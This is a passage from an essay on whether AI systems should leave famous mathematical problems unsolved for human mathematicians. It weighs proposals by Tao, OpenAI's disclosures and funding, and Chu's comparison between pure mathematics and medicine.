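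Weinreich's argument is close to Yudkowsky's defence of challenge, but Weinreich also has other reasons. He expects universities to stop paying mathematicians if machines can write the papers, and he considers AI dangerous to everyone. Someone could share both fears without valuing challenge.

Terence Tao has looked for ways to use AI in mathematics without exhausting the subject. On 5 September, Tao (2026) proposed that companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions. He has also proposed marking some problems as needing analysis, not just an answer. Mathematicians could then specify the kind of help they want, instead of asking for everything or nothing. But this would work only if nearly everyone respected the marks. If a rumour can draw AI effort to a problem, as Tao warned, competitors could use public marks to choose their targets. A single superintelligence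 could honour the marks more reliably than several rival companies and their customers.

The laboratories did more to help people understand the proofs than to leave problems alone. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that AGMAI's advice shaped the October release. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing costs and figures on how many problems it had tried, and it promised to fund workshops on the major results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports a $15 million effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI's work. But OpenAI did not accept the request to stop. It said in the October announcement that continuing to test its internal models on mathematics is important because this helps it build tools for science.

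These mathematicians know the subject and have argued with one another for months, yet they still want very different things. This is some evidence that reflection leaves people divided over whether they want challenges left to them, but not strong evidence, because a few months is a short time and many of the mathematicians are worried about their jobs.

### Mathematicians and patients

Chu compares mathematics with medicine, using an example from her friend Marcel Goh in which a doctor can use an AI tool to diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately. Goh thinks it would be unethical not to use the tool, and Chu agrees. But she thinks most pure mathematicians have no such duty, because their work rarely affects anyone except other mathematicians. Chu makes the same exception for medicine as Yudkowsky does, even though an AI proof had ruined her morning on the day she wrote her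 essay.

| | A cure | A proof in pure mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from it now | Patients, who live | People who want to know the answer, and the company that publishes it |
| Who loses | Researchers who wanted to find it | Mathematicians working on the problem, and students who might have |
| What a year's delay costs | Deaths, in a number we can estimate | Usually little, but occasionally a useful application |
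| Can the losers opt out? | Partly, if the machine treats patients without explaining the biology | Hardly, once anyone publishes |

Patients have more at stake than researchers, and there are usually far more of them. In mathematics, only a tiny minority have strong wishes. About 8,000 people have endorsed the Fields Medallists' statement, roughly one in a million people worldwide. Suppose all of them wanted AI to leave famous problems alone, with a strength of 10 each. If everyone else wanted the answers with an average strength of 0.00001, the two sides would be about equal. So wishes too faint for anyone to notice could decide the result for mathematics in a weighing like the one in the cure example. Counting only wishes above some minimum strength would protect the mathematicians, but it would also protect any other small group with an intense wish to stop something.

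Some of the people who would lose out are also hard to count. Chu points out that graduate students learn by solving the modest problems that AI now handles best. If AI leaves none of those problems for students, the people who lose most may be those who never become mathematicians. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who sees a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". That would be bad for many people who have never enjoyed a hard problem, because nobody could check a machine's work.

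The weakest part of Chu's comparison is the claim that pure mathematics affects hardly anyone. *Math after AI*, a reply to Weinreich, recalls that G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. People have since used number theory in cryptography and relativity in satellite navigation. Suppose that delaying a theorem by a year has a one in a thousand chance of delaying, also by a year, a treatment that saves ten thousand lives a year. The delay would then cause ten deaths on average, though it would almost always cause none. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be far lower. But anyone who defends restraint in mathematics is probably accepting some such risk on behalf of patients who know nothing about it.

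A superintelligence might predict better than Hardy did which theorems will matter to medicine. It could release the proofs of those and leave the rest to people. But it might have to prove them all first to tell which ones matter. It would then have a large stock of finished proofs, and when OpenAI was in that position, mathematicians advised it to publish.
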